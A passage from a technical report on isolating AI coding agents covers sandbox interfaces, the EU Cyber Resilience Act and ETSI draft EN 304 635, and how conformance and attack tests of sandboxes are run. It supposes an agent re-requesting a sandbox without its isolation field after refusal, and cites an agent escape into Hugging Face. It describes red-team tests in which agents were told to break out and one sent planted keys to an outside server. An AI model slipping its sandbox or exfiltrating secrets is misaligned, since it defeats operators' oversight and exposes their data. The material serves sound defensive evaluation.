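WASI, the set of standard imports for WebAssembly, handles missing functions more strictly. Its first widely used version was a single collection of Unix-like functions. Version 0.2, released in January 2024, divides them into packages, including ones for files, network sockets, clocks, random numbers and web requests. Each package has a name and a version number, such as `wasi:filesystem@0.2.0`.

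A program built for version 0.2 lists the interfaces it imports, and the operator's engine can read that list before running any code. If the engine does not supply one of those interfaces, the program does not start. A reviewer can establish from the list alone that a tool has no network access.

The list is coarse, though, and can show that a tool uses files but not which ones. WASI also doesn't indicate whether the engine shares a process with other customers' code or runs inside a microVM. Its version number describes the form of the functions, so it would be the same in both cases.

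### One request and three boundaries

Suppose the developer's framework sends the following request, in simplified form, to three suppliers.

```
image:     node-tests, identified by hash
command:   npm test
writable:  /work/repo
limits:    2 processors, 4 GiB of memory
expires:   after 30 minutes
```

One supplier uses runc, another uses gVisor, and a third uses Kata with a microVM. Each returns a sandbox identifier, then the status "running", then the test output. All three satisfy the interface, so the framework needs no special code for any of them. Their isolation boundaries differ in only some of the cases that matter to the developer.

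| What a hostile install script tries | runc | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a bug in the Linux kernel | Can take over the host and every sandbox on it | Reaches the Sentry, which has different code | Can take over the guest's kernel but needs another flaw to reach the host |
| Uploading the repository to an outside server | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Reading a password that the framework put in an environment variable | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

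The last two rows are the same because the request didn't mention the network or credentials and each supplier used its own default, assumed here to be an open connection. Paying more for a microVM would not have helped with either.

The request is portable, but the three sandboxes may not be equally secure, and the exchange does not record which attacks each one should resist.

### Fields that would show the difference

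Four additional fields would make most of this visible. Each needs both the value the caller requests and the value the supplier returns, because a copy of the request is not evidence of what happened.

| Field | What the caller requests | What the supplier returns |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary type | A list of acceptable types, and whose code may share the kernel | The runtime and version in use, with any settings that widen its access |
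| Egress default | Deny, plus the permitted destinations and protocols | The component that applies the rules, and whether it runs outside the sandbox |
| Credential handling | No secrets inside, placeholders that an outside proxy replaces, or real values | The name of every secret inside, including those the platform added |
| Evidence | None, a statement from the operator, or a signed record | The statement or record, produced outside the sandbox |

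The boundary field should contain a list of isolation kinds rather than a minimum grade, because the four kinds have no single ranking. It also has to cover sharing, since containers in the same Kata pod normally run on one guest kernel.

Some products already include egress in the creation request. Docker lets a user select an egress policy when creating a sandbox, with rules that allow or deny particular destinations. Each rule applies to TCP, UDP or both, and the default is TCP only. UDP carries most name lookups and a good deal of web traffic, so a common egress field would have to state which protocols it covers. It should also identify the component that enforces the rules, because a Kubernetes cluster accepts network rules even if its networking software does not implement them, and the rules then have no effect.

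Platforms sometimes add credentials that nobody requested. Kubernetes, for example, gives each pod a token for the cluster's API unless the operator turns this off. A field that covered only the developer's secrets would miss that token. The MXC preview avoided a related risk on Windows, where ProcessContainer built a fresh set of environment variables, so secrets in the framework's variables did not reach the agent's code.

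Evidence produced inside the sandbox, including anything from `execd`, has little value against an attacker who controls the sandbox. A statement from the operator is enough for a developer who trusts the operator and only wants to catch configuration mistakes.

A common interface may also need a field for whether a sandbox is reused between jobs. Holmwood found that MXC's Windows Sandbox backend ran jobs in a full virtual machine but kept the same one running between them, so changes made by one script could persist into the next.

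### When a runtime cannot meet a request

When a runtime cannot satisfy a field, the safest response is to refuse the request before any of the agent's code runs and to name the field. CodeReport Global gives MXC users similar advice, and warns that MXC's platform support check is only a first step, since a supported machine may still lack a particular control.

The MXC preview sometimes gave a program more or less access than the developer had requested, without reporting the difference. On macOS, it allowed all traffic even when the policy listed only a few hosts. A standard should always forbid granting more access than the developer approved. On Windows, the backend for separate user accounts silently dropped requests to share a whole drive or the Windows folder, because the operating system would have extended the permission to everything underneath. This was a sensible emergency measure,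 but a tool that needed those files would have failed for no obvious reason. The supplier should at least report such a reduction.

Refusing every imperfect match would make the interface hard to use, so callers need a way to separate requirements from preferences. The issuer of a website's security certificate can mark an extension as critical, and software that does not recognise a critical extension must reject the certificate. A sandbox request could similarly mark "deny egress" as critical and leave "start within a second" as a preference. Old OCI runtimes would ignore both the field and its marking, so a caller would first need to confirm that the runtime supports critical fields.

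A supplier should not replace the boundary a caller requests with a different one, even one it considers stronger. A microVM used in place of gVisor, for example, might share more of the host's files or run without a GPU that the task needs. A caller that accepts either can list both in the boundary field.

The supplier should check the fields again whenever a paused sandbox resumes or a snapshot starts on another machine. The new machine may have an older kernel or a different runtime, and the original check covered only the machine where the sandbox first started.

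OpenSandbox is designed so that an agent can request its own sandbox in the middle of a task. If its request for a microVM were refused, an agent trying hard to finish its work might ask again without the boundary field. Microsoft's announcement of MXC states that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". To apply that principle here, the operator would set minimum values on the server that receives the requests, and the agent could only make them stricter.

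Kubernetes administrators can already write rules that reject any pod without an approved RuntimeClass. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft planned to add central policies for MXC through Intune, its service for managing company computers, "soon" after the October release. Until an operator sets up such controls, whoever requests a sandbox also decides how much isolation the agent gets.

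## The European draft standard for hypervisors and container runtimes

ETSI, one of the three official European standards bodies, is drafting a security standard for hypervisors and container runtimes, EN 304 635. These two categories cover most of the isolation technology that agents run on. The standard will support the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The draft sets detailed isolation requirements and explains how to check them, but it excludes "any usage of AI agents" from its scope.

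### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must assess each product's risks, ship it with a secure default configuration and fix its vulnerabilities for as long as they support it. They can check their own compliance for most products, but the Act sets stricter procedures for the "important" products in Annex III, which it divides into Class I and the more sensitive Class II.

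Hypervisors and container runtimes are the first entry in Class II, followed by firewalls and tamper-resistant chips. The European Commission's *Important products with digital elements* (2025), an annex to Implementing Regulation 2025/2392, defines these categories. A hypervisor allocates computing resources and runs virtual machines that are logically separated from each other, from the hardware, or both. A container runtime manages containers "running on a single host operating system as isolated processes".

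Under Article 7 of the Act, a product's class depends on its core function, and a product does not become an important product just by containing one. A coding agent that comes with a microVM is therefore probably not a Class II product, though the microVM software would be one if a company sold it separately.

Many agent sandboxes are not products in the Act's sense. Pure online services are exempt, and so is software that a company uses only internally, according to Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. A developer who rents a sandbox from a cloud company is usually buying a service. The Act does cover online services that a product needs in order to work, but in April 2026 the ETSI draft had only an empty annex for them.

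Article 32 gives the manufacturer of a Class II product three ways to show that it complies:

- An independent assessor examines the design and the supporting evidence, and the manufacturer then ensures that every copy matches the approved version.
- An independent assessor approves the manufacturer's quality system for design, production and testing, and continues to check it.
- The manufacturer obtains a European cybersecurity certificate of at least the "substantial" level, if a suitable scheme exists.

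Operating systems are in Class I, so their makers can avoid the independent assessor by fully applying a harmonised standard. This is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, and products that meet it are presumed to comply with the law. Container runtimes face the stricter Class II procedure, which is slightly odd because the host's kernel does nearly all the isolating. Class II products still need the assessor, but a harmonised standard gives the assessor and the manufacturer an agreed set of requirements and tests.

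Under the same article of the Act, the manufacturer of an open-source product in either class can assess it without an outside body if it publishes the technical documentation. Runc, gVisor, Firecracker and Kata Containers are all open source, so a company that sold one of them as open source could take this route. A company selling a closed-source hypervisor could not, even if most of the code came from open-source projects.

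People who publish code outside any commercial activity have no duties under the Act. A foundation that supports open-source software meant for commercial use has a few, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with the authorities. The Act calls such an organisation an open-source software steward.

The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its duties start in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents within 24 hours. Most other duties, including the Class II procedures, apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on sale by then have to meet the new requirements only if the manufacturer later changes them substantially, although the reporting duty applies to them too. Docker's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that container runtimes distributed commercially in the EU are covered.

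### Two types of product

The April 2026 draft of ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for Virtualisation Execution Stack (VES) and Container Execution Stack (CES)* divides products into two types. A virtualisation execution stack has a hypervisor and can also include the system that manages it. A container execution stack has a runtime, such as runc, and can also include an engine, such as Docker, and an orchestrator, such as Kubernetes.

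The draft covers the optional parts only if the manufacturer supplies or is responsible for them. A product with neither a hypervisor nor a container runtime is outside the standard. This would probably exclude a sandbox server that starts containers through the customer's own copy of Docker. Such a server can still undo much of Docker's protection, as Daytona does by starting its containers in privileged mode.

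The draft treats the host's operating system as part of the environment, unless the manufacturer bundles it with a hypervisor. It lists what the operating system should provide, including system-call filters and namespaces, and makes whoever assembles the system responsible for ensuring this. A separate draft covers operating systems. Its scope, published by the Estonian standards body EVS, excludes hypervisors and container runtimes because they have their own standard.

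KVM is hard to place under this division because it is a hypervisor component inside the Linux kernel. If a company sold Firecracker without an operating system, the assessor would have to decide whether KVM was part of the product or part of its surroundings. An assessment that left KVM out would miss the component that controls which memory each guest can reach.

### Three use cases and three classes

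The requirements that apply to a product depend on where customers will use it. The draft defines three use cases for each type of product and assigns each use case a level of risk.

| Risk | Hypervisors | Container runtimes | Classes that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | UC-V1: an isolated host with a few unchanging virtual machines for non-critical work | UC-C1: a device with limited connectivity, or a laptop used for personal projects | Basic |
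| Medium | UC-V2: general business work, often on machines that several customers or departments share | UC-C2: the same, including automated build and test systems | Basic and Elevated |
| High | UC-V3: critical or regulated work, typically with customers who don't trust each other | UC-C3: the same, typically with untrusted containers that change often | Basic, Elevated and Advanced |

The isolation classes are cumulative, so a high-risk product has to meet all three. For some other subjects, a higher class replaces the lower one. For example, a Basic product checks a container image by comparing cryptographic hashes, and an Elevated product also verifies who published or approved the image. An Advanced product does the same with keys that nobody can change during normal operation.

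A manufacturer whose product fits none of the use cases chooses the closest one and justifies the choice. The April draft's rules for this choice are inconsistent. One clause requires the product to be at least as risky as the chosen use case, while another requires the use case to be at least as risky as the product. Only the second protects customers, and it is probably what the drafters meant, since both clauses also forbid a choice that would reduce the requirements.

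Coding agents would be difficult to classify even without the exclusion. One of the draft's examples of low risk is a laptop that runs Docker Desktop for personal projects. An agent on that laptop may install packages written by strangers and have access to the developer's passwords. The code it runs resembles the "dynamic, untrusted containers" of the high-risk use case, but a failure on one laptop might do only modest harm. Two manufacturers could reasonably choose different use cases for the same sandbox, and that choice would determine whether it had to support anything stronger than an ordinary container.

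### Isolation requirements for containers

Under the Basic requirement, REQ-CRS-CN-ISO-001, a runtime must isolate containers' processes, file systems, networks and shares of the machine's resources from one another, using operating-system mechanisms under its control. It must also support configurations in which one container cannot read, change or interfere with anything that belongs to another. Runc can do this with namespaces and control groups.

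REQ-CRS-CN-ISO-002, the Elevated requirement, is meant to protect the host. Operators must be able to remove kernel capabilities from a container, deny it access to the host's devices and sensitive file systems, and block system calls that its "declared workload" does not need. The draft names system-call filters and mandatory access control as suitable mechanisms but accepts equivalents, so gVisor could comply without an AppArmor profile.

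Declaring a workload works less well for agents than for software like a web server, which makes a fairly predictable set of system calls. Nobody can list in advance every call that an agent's install scripts and test suites will need, so an operator would have to allow a broad set and accept the extra exposure.

The Advanced requirement, REQ-CRS-CN-ISO-003, matters most for hostile code. A runtime must be able to run containers in "hardened isolation environments", where an attacker who takes over a container does not directly gain equivalent access to the host's kernel or to other containers. The draft's examples are runtimes based on microVMs, user-space kernels, and additional layers of virtualisation or sandboxing. Kata is an existing runtime that uses microVMs, and gVisor is one that uses a user-space kernel.

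Under a note to the requirement, hardened isolation need not be the default for every container. Runc alone could not pass, but a product that combined runc with Kata could, even if it ran every container on the host's kernel until an administrator changed a setting. This is reasonable for general-purpose software, because stronger isolation can reduce speed or compatibility. But a buyer who knew only that a product met the Advanced class could not tell what kind of sandbox an agent was running in.

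### Isolation requirements for virtual machines

The four hypervisor requirements are also cumulative.

| Requirement | Class | What the hypervisor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| REQ-H-VM-ISO-001 | Basic | Stop a virtual machine from reading or changing another's resources, or slowing it by more than the configured sharing policy allows. This covers the processor, memory, devices and interrupts |
| REQ-H-VM-ISO-002 | Elevated | Provide a way to stop one virtual machine from locking others out by exhausting something they share, such as a source of random numbers |
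| REQ-H-VM-ISO-003 | Advanced | Reduce the risk from known side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as the timing of shared hardware |
| REQ-H-VM-ISO-004 | Advanced | Make privileged software on the host use defined, auditable interfaces to reach a guest's memory or processor state, and prevent or detect access by any other route |

The draft's requirements for hypervisors are stricter in form than those for container runtimes. A hypervisor mostly has to enforce a result, whereas a container runtime often only has to support a configuration that would achieve it. This is partly because a container's protection depends much more on its settings.

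The side-channel requirement would be hard to assess for the hypervisor alone, because some defences depend on the operator's settings. The word "known" also means that a result applies only as of the date of the assessment, because researchers keep finding new side-channel attacks.

REQ-H-VM-ISO-004 protects the guest from the host, which is also one of Airlock's aims. The draft requires less than Airlock does, since a hypervisor could comply by detecting improper access after it happened, which might be too late to protect an agent's credentials.

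### Networks and outside services

Under separate network requirements, a container runtime at the Elevated level must support rules for traffic between containers, between container networks, and between those networks and the host or management network. This requirement does not mention internet destinations, so a runtime could meet it and still let an install script in the repository example upload the source code to a stranger's server.

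A supervisor that filters outbound traffic might instead count as a firewall. The Commission defines firewalls as products that protect a network or system by monitoring and restricting traffic to and from it. Firewalls are also in Class II and have their own draft standard, so a company selling a sandbox and a supervisor might need to apply both standards.

*What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026), an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, found at least six incompatible systems for numbering requirements across ETSI's drafts. Most drafts follow the order of the Act's requirements, but the one for hypervisors and containers is organized by component. Anyone combining the standards for the operating system, runtime and firewall would have to work out which one covered each part of the sandbox.

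### How an assessor checks hardened isolation

Each assessment case in the draft has the same parts: the requirement, the objective, the preparation, the activities, the verdict and the evidence. Case AC-CRS-CN-ISO-003 checks the Advanced container requirement. The assessor needs documentation of the hardened environments and how to enable them, and a test machine that can run one container in hardened mode and another in standard mode. The work then has four steps:

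1. The assessor sets up a container in hardened mode and verifies from its configuration or status that the mode is on.
2. From inside this container, the assessor attempts actions that would normally indicate a compromised host if they succeeded. Examples are using the host's kernel interfaces directly, opening the host's files, entering another container's namespaces and gaining privileges on the host. The hardened layer has to block or confine them all.
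3. With a second container running, the assessor tries to attach to its processes, open its files or insert code into it. These attempts have to fail.
4. The assessor verifies that administrators can identify the containers in hardened mode, for example through labels, status commands or logs.

The runtime passes if administrators can configure hardened mode for selected containers and a compromised container in that mode does not directly gain equivalent access to the host's kernel or other containers. It fails if the mode is missing or cannot be configured, or if a compromised container in that mode can reach the kernel or other containers in a way that defeats the mode's purpose.

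The assessor has to keep the configuration of the hardened containers, documentation of the design and its threat model, and logs or traces of the blocked attempts. If the design depends on features of the machine, such as hardware virtualisation, the assessor also needs evidence that the machine has them. Under the draft's general rules, an assessment is incomplete if evidence is missing, inconsistent or insufficient.

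The first step is only as reliable as the status information it uses. The name of a Kubernetes RuntimeClass, for example, would not be enough. An assessor with access to the host could get better evidence, for instance by checking that a container in a Kata sandbox had its own virtual machine.

AC-CRS-CN-ISO-003 sets no level of skill or persistence for the assessor's attempts to break out. The draft's general procedure gives resistance to a defined level of attack, on a scale from the Common Criteria certification system, as an example of a pass mark. Without such a level, one assessor might spend an afternoon on ordinary commands and another might spend weeks on the Sentry, and both could record a pass.

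The reporting rules limit this problem somewhat. An assessment report must link each threat to a risk level, a requirement, the work done, the evidence and the verdict. An independent reviewer should be able to reconstruct the decision without access to the product, and could then see how little testing a pass was based on.

The April draft has assessment cases only for hypervisors and container runtimes. It has none for container engines, orchestrators or the systems that manage virtual machines, and the tables linking threats to their requirements are left to a future version. The omitted components often choose which runtime or settings a sandbox gets, so an agent's operator would probably want them assessed too.

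### What the exclusion of AI agents may mean

ETSI completed a new version of the draft, V1.0.1, in June 2026 and submitted it for public comment. Its scope keeps the sentence on AI agents word for word. The April version does not define "AI agent" or explain what counts as "usage", so any account of the sentence's effect is an interpretation.

On a narrow reading, it covers agents that are part of the product or help run it. For example, an orchestrator might use an agent to decide where to start containers or how to respond to a fault. The standard has no requirements for agents with such authority, so the drafters may simply have wanted to avoid suggesting otherwise.

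The word "any" supports a broader reading that also excludes agents running inside the containers or virtual machines. The drafters evidently considered AI as a workload, because the medium-risk use case for containers includes running AI models on local devices for tasks such as video analysis. They may have regarded agents as different because an agent chooses its own actions.

Under the broader reading, the manufacturer of a runtime sold specifically for agents could not rely on this standard for the product's main purpose, because a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only within its scope. The manufacturer would have to show by other means that the runtime met the Act's requirements, and an independent assessor would have no agreed standard for judging the evidence.

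The exclusion could not exempt the runtime from the Act itself. The Act requires manufacturers to consider a product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use, and it contains no general exception for agents. The Commission's list of Class I products includes browsers "with AI agent integration".

General-purpose runtimes are in an easier position. A company selling a container platform for ordinary business software could still use the standard for that purpose. But if many of its customers also ran agents, the company would find it hard to argue that this use was unforeseeable, and its risk assessment would need to cover it. Leaving the word "agent" out of its advertising would probably not change this.

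The exclusion makes little technical difference to the seven isolation requirements. A hostile install script can attack a kernel in the same ways whether a person or an agent started it. A manufacturer could therefore apply these requirements to an agent sandbox voluntarily and publish the results, as long as it did not claim a presumption of conformity for that use. The manufacturer would still need its own rules for egress, credentials and the supervisor.

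ETSI could remove much of the uncertainty by stating whether "usage" includes running an agent as an ordinary workload. If the term does not include this, ETSI could add a use case for agents and assign it a risk level. Until then, a buyer should not assume that conformity with the standard covers agents.

### WebAssembly and lighter sandboxes

WebAssembly appears neither in the Commission's definition of container runtimes nor among ETSI's examples of them. Under the Commission's definition, containers package software with its dependencies and have to run as isolated processes on one operating system. The packaging part could loosely describe a WebAssembly module, but a WebAssembly engine often runs many modules inside a single process.

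A WebAssembly engine such as Wasmtime is therefore probably outside the category when a company supplies it as a standalone product. A container runtime that accepts WebAssembly modules alongside ordinary images is more likely to be covered. The engine's exclusion is open to some dispute because the ETSI draft includes container isolation through "OS or application-level mechanisms", and a WebAssembly engine could count as an application-level mechanism.

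If an engine belongs to none of the Act's special categories, its manufacturer can assess it without an outside body. The Act's general requirements still apply, but the manufacturer would have to rely on general standards for secure development and vulnerability handling, which are not yet finished. A buyer would then have no European standard for questions specific to WebAssembly, such as whether the compiler preserves its memory checks or what an imported function is allowed to do.

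The draft standard also poorly covers the tools that confine agents on developers' machines. Landlock and Seatbelt are operating system features, so they belong under the Class I standard for operating systems. Bubblewrap is harder to classify because it isolates processes but does not package software or manage containers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox relies on bubblewrap and Seatbelt, so its users would probably benefit little from the container requirements.

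### Objections from open-source developers

Some open-source developers have worried that the requirements would be too heavy for their projects. merlijn-sebrechts objected to two parts of an early draft in *Please give your feedback on EU CRA standards for container runtime systems*, an issue addressed to the maintainers of MicroK8s, a small version of Kubernetes. According to the issue, projects such as MicroK8s would have to support trusted execution environments, which are hardware-protected areas for code and data, and constantly check the integrity of their own program files. merlijn-sebrechts urged the maintainers to comment on anything they considered disproportionate.

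ETSI has largely removed the basis for the first objection. A November 2025 revision allowed Advanced products to use software rather than hardware mechanisms for isolation, integrity and confidentiality, and made the hardware-assisted requirements optional. In April 2026, ETSI replaced the names of particular hardware technologies with general descriptions. Its record of changes mentions comments from Google and from XCP-ng, an open-source virtualisation platform, but does not credit the MicroK8s issue, so it is unclear whether the issue had any influence.

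The April draft states that the absence of hardware protection does not by itself make a product deficient, but software must then provide equivalent security. One test of equivalence is whether the product can protect its keys even from other privileged software. On an ordinary machine, software that controls the kernel can usually read any program's memory, so a small project might find a software-only version harder to build than the hardware-based one.

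The second objection still partly holds. At the Advanced level, a container runtime must check its security-critical parts against a trusted record, either periodically or continuously, and respond automatically if something has changed. Periodic checks are less demanding than continuous ones, and products for low-risk and medium-risk use are exempt. But a volunteer project whose software ended up in a hospital or a telephone network might still receive requests for a feature it had not planned to build.

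Remote attestation is now optional even for Advanced products. This makes the standard easier for small projects to meet but less useful to customers who want to verify a cloud company's sandbox. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, has listed the drafting group's calls among the meetings it follows.

### Where the draft stands

EN 304 635 is not yet a harmonised standard. The public comment period on ETSI's June version ran from 14 July to 14 September 2026, according to the Lithuanian standards body. The cyberresilienceact.eu overview of all 17 product drafts gives 13 August as the opening date. The July date fits better with DIN (2026), which shows that the German standards body began work on adopting the draft on 16 July.

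On 11 November 2026, cyberresilienceact.eu reported that the comment periods for all 17 drafts had closed and a formal vote was still to come. The wording could still change. The Commission had not cited any standard for the Cyber Resilience Act in the Official Journal, so none gave manufacturers a presumption of conformity.

ETSI had aimed to publish the standard in the second half of 2026. The Class II procedures apply in about a year, and manufacturers can rely on the standard from the start only if the Commission cites the finished version by then. If the Commission doesn't, they will still have to meet the Act's requirements.

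## What conformance tests can establish

Buyers have no reliable way to compare sandboxes for AI agents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *The AI escape is a red herring* (Whiteley, 2026) argued that the real problem was this inability to compare sandboxes, not the escape. A conformance test is a repeatable check that an implementation does what a specification says. It helps buyers only if they know what a pass means, and for a sandbox a pass could mean any of four things.

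| Test | What the tester does | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface test | Sends requests and compares the responses with the specification | Software written for the interface should work | The sandbox may isolate very little |
| Refusal test | Attempts actions that the policy forbids | The sandbox blocked those attempts | Another route to the same file or address may be open |
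| Deployment check | Compares the running system with its declared configuration | The declared protections were on at that moment | The protections may be badly chosen or contain bugs |
| Attack test | Gives skilled people or AI models time to break the boundary | Those attackers failed with the time and knowledge they had | A better attacker may succeed, or someone may find a new bug |

### Existing suites mostly test interfaces

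The Open Container Initiative's *runtime-tools* can check that a bundle is valid and test whether a runtime follows the OCI runtime specification. Anyone can run the tests. In a sample run in the OCI's documentation, 4,381 of 4,962 checks passed, 14 failed and 567 were pending. One failure was a test of limits on huge pages (unusually large blocks of memory), which ended with an error. Someone has to read the details to find out whether such a failure matters.

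According to runc's own *Spec conformance*, runc implements version 1.3.0 of the specification except for three features. One of these is a rule that a container must fail if a "poststart hook" fails. A hook is a program that the runtime starts at a set point, so this gap matters to an operator who uses one to launch a monitoring tool. The developers of youki, a runtime written in Rust, rewrote the tests in Rust because, according to youki's *integration_test*, the originals required other programming languages and had problems on some machines.

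Even a perfect conformance score would reveal little about isolation. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Runtime Spec v1.1* (2023) notes that runc, gVisor and Kata Containers all implement the same specification, although runc shares the host's kernel with the container and Kata does not.

The Open Container Initiative has a separate suite for registries, the servers that store container images. According to the initiative's *OCI Distribution Spec Conformance Redesign* (2026), the old results gave only a pass or fail for each of four groups of functions. The new suite lets testers select functions more precisely and includes invalid inputs. Both changes would suit a sandbox standard, since a single "pass" for networking could hide a missing rule about UDP.

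The Certified Kubernetes programme has the clearest publication process. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body, runs the programme, but each supplier tests its own product with the official suite and may not skip any test. CNCF requires the supplier to submit the logs and an explanation of how to reproduce the results, normally on a public website. Automated checks look for missing or failed tests before a reviewer approves the submission.

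More than 90 products have CNCF's Kubernetes conformance certification, and suppliers must certify a newer version at least once a year. CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance* says customers can run the same tests on their own systems, so they don't have to trust the supplier's logs. The public record is incomplete, however, because the programme's terms allow a supplier that doesn't use the certification mark to ask CNCF to keep its results private.

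A newer programme, Kubernetes AI Conformance, covers platforms for AI work, including agents. It grew from 18 certified platforms in November 2025 to 31 in March 2026. CNCF (2026) says the programme lets agents work "without the chance of escaping their assigned limits". The evidence it collects cannot support that claim, because most submissions, according to CNCF's *Kubernetes AI Conformance*, are a checklist with links to public documentation. CNCF planned to introduce automated tests later in 2026.

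WebAssembly has one test suite for the core language and another for WASI. The WebAssembly runtime wazero passes the core tests for versions 1.0 and 2.0, according to its developers. Some core tests can also serve as refusal tests, because the specification requires a runtime to stop a module that tries to read outside its memory.

The WASI suite runs small compiled programs and compares their output with the expected results. According to WASI.dev, it works with several runtimes, including Wasmtime, and covers WASI versions 0.1 and 0.3. The project has published daily results for two runtimes in its code repository (WebAssembly, *WASI Testsuite*, 2022). However, Wingo complained in *get wasi-testsuite passing on linux/win/mac* (October 2025) that the suite was of limited use until its tests passed on every platform, and listed problems in Wasmtime on Linux, Windows and macOS.

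A fixed suite covers only the cases its developers thought of. *WASIT* (2025), a testing system from the University of Georgia, instead generates sequences of WASI calls and looks for differences between runtimes. It found 48 new bugs in six popular runtimes, which shows how much a standard suite can miss, though many of the bugs may be unrelated to security.

### Checking what is actually running

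A correct policy file has no effect if the sandbox never loads it. In September 2026 GitHub released a validator for its coding agent's company-wide settings, because badly formed or unsupported settings could stop policies from being enforced. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, by the consultancy Convective, says validation alone is not enough and recommends starting a new session after every policy change, checking which rules the agent has loaded, and then trying to break them with a saved script.

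Kubernetes can reject some bad configurations before a sandbox starts. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* refuses any sandbox that uses the host's network or does not request the runtime class named `gvisor`. The policy checks only the requested name and does not verify the runtime behind it. Plimsoll, an open-source sandbox service from plimsollmark, reports which isolation boundary each run used. Such a report is closer to what a deployment check requires, if it comes from outside the sandbox.

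A conformance test can give the wrong result if it checks only part of a program. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined Arrakis, a sandbox product based on microVMs, its main thread had no system-call filter, but the other 32 threads did. A tester who checked only the main thread would have reported that the filter was off.

The same study found large differences in how soon products adopt new versions of their isolation engines, with delays ranging from close to zero to more than 471 days. The self-hosted version of E2B, which uses Firecracker, had gone 399 days without changing its default engine version. A test of the latest Firecracker would therefore be weak evidence about a default E2B installation, so a test report needs to name the version tested.

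### Three comparisons of agent sandboxes

In September 2026, the German consultancy TNG Technology Consulting published *AI Insight #5*, a comparison of four sandboxes, two of which it had built. The test project contained fake API keys and user data, and a folder outside it held fake secrets. The testers turned off the agent's approval prompts and told it to break out. The models they used included Claude Opus and Sonnet.

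The tests covered six kinds of attack: reading the project's keys, reading files outside the project, changing files outside it, reaching the internet, sending data out, and running dangerous commands. None of the four products blocked every attack.

| Product | What it blocked | What it did not block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox, on macOS | Writes outside the project | Reads and network access, so the agent sent the keys to an outside server |
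| Nono, which uses Landlock or Seatbelt | Access outside the permitted folders | Reading one secret file in a permitted folder on Linux. Network limits needed careful configuration |
| OMAC, built by TNG | Access to the keys and to files outside the project. A proxy controlled the network | TNG does not specify |
| A Docker-based sandbox, built by TNG | Access to the keys, the host's files and the open network | Deletion of the container's own files |

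These results are useful as refusal tests of particular set-ups. Claude Code's sandbox can restrict network destinations, for example, so a different configuration might have stopped the leak. OMAC asks the user to approve access as the agent works, so its protection depends partly on the user's answers. The deletion in the Docker-based sandbox left the host untouched, which many operators would count as a success. The results also call for caution because TNG does not report how often it repeated each attack and has an interest in two of the products. It concludes that any of the four is better than no sandbox.

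On 23 November 2026, the Swiss company Kudelski Security published *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), which compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. Only nono also appears in TNG's comparison, so a buyer could not combine the two into one ranking. The four products also do different jobs. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox put the agent in a microVM, whereas OpenShell's main addition is its supervisor.

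Red Hat, which sells a product based on Kata, reports a more controlled experiment in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026). It ran the same agent software in three set-ups: a Kata microVM, OpenShell in an ordinary container, and OpenShell inside a Kata microVM. One attack tried to send the agent's environment variables, which can include keys, to a test server. The other used a known Linux kernel flaw to change data outside the container.

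Kata alone stopped only the kernel attack, OpenShell alone stopped only the leak, and the two together stopped both. The testers ran the harmful commands directly instead of waiting for a model to obey a malicious instruction, which made the results easier to interpret. To find out whether the kernel attack had crossed the boundary, they inspected a fresh container on the same machine.

Red Hat's test is good evidence that the two layers do different work, but not that the combination would withstand other attacks. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left replays of known exploits out of their study because a replay tests one exploit rather than a class of bugs, and many sandboxes pass simply because their design lacks what the exploit targets.

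### What 300 clean trials can show

Testers often report that a sandbox "never failed". How much this means depends on the number of trials. Suppose that each trial fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

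The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 clean trials, the bound is 0.99 per cent, which means that if the true failure rate were higher, a tester would see 300 clean trials less than 5 per cent of the time. For 25 clean trials, the bound is about 11 per cent.

Repeated trials are a sensible way to measure accidents, such as how often a sandbox fails to delete its files after an ordinary job. At a failure rate just under 1 per cent, a company that runs 10,000 jobs a day could still have up to about 100 failures daily. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, it would need about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to vary as real jobs do, because running one script 300 times may reveal little more than running it once.

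The calculation fails for an attacker, who doesn't choose actions at random. If only one command in a million triggers a flaw, a tester who tries 300 random commands will miss it 99.97 per cent of the time, but an attacker who knows the command can succeed on every attempt. The kernel flaw in Red Hat's experiment was like this. It was in Linux for nine years before anyone found it, and the exploit then worked every time on machines without the fix. The many containers that had run without trouble in those years gave no useful limit on the risk.

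Sandbox failures are not independent, because one reusable bug can open every sandbox that runs the same version. Attackers also learn from each refusal. Even without learning, an attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, and an AI agent can easily make that many.

In an attack test, the attackers' effort is more informative than the number of trials in which containment held. A report should give the attackers' skills, time and tools, their access to the source code, and any partial successes. The ETSI draft's assessment cases do not yet specify a level of effort. Testers could also show that their attackers are competent by secretly giving them an older version of the system with a known flaw and recording how long they take to find it.

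A lack of published flaws is even weaker evidence. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found none for libkrun, the engine beneath Microsandbox, but they also found no academic study of it and no public programme testing it with malformed input. They therefore left libkrun out of their ranking on that measure, and they treat an inconclusive result as neither a pass nor a fail.

### A test plan for the repository task

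For the repository example, including the push to GitHub, a tester could plant marked dummy secrets on the host, set up an outside server to record any connections, and then run the following tests.

| Subject | What the tester tries | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
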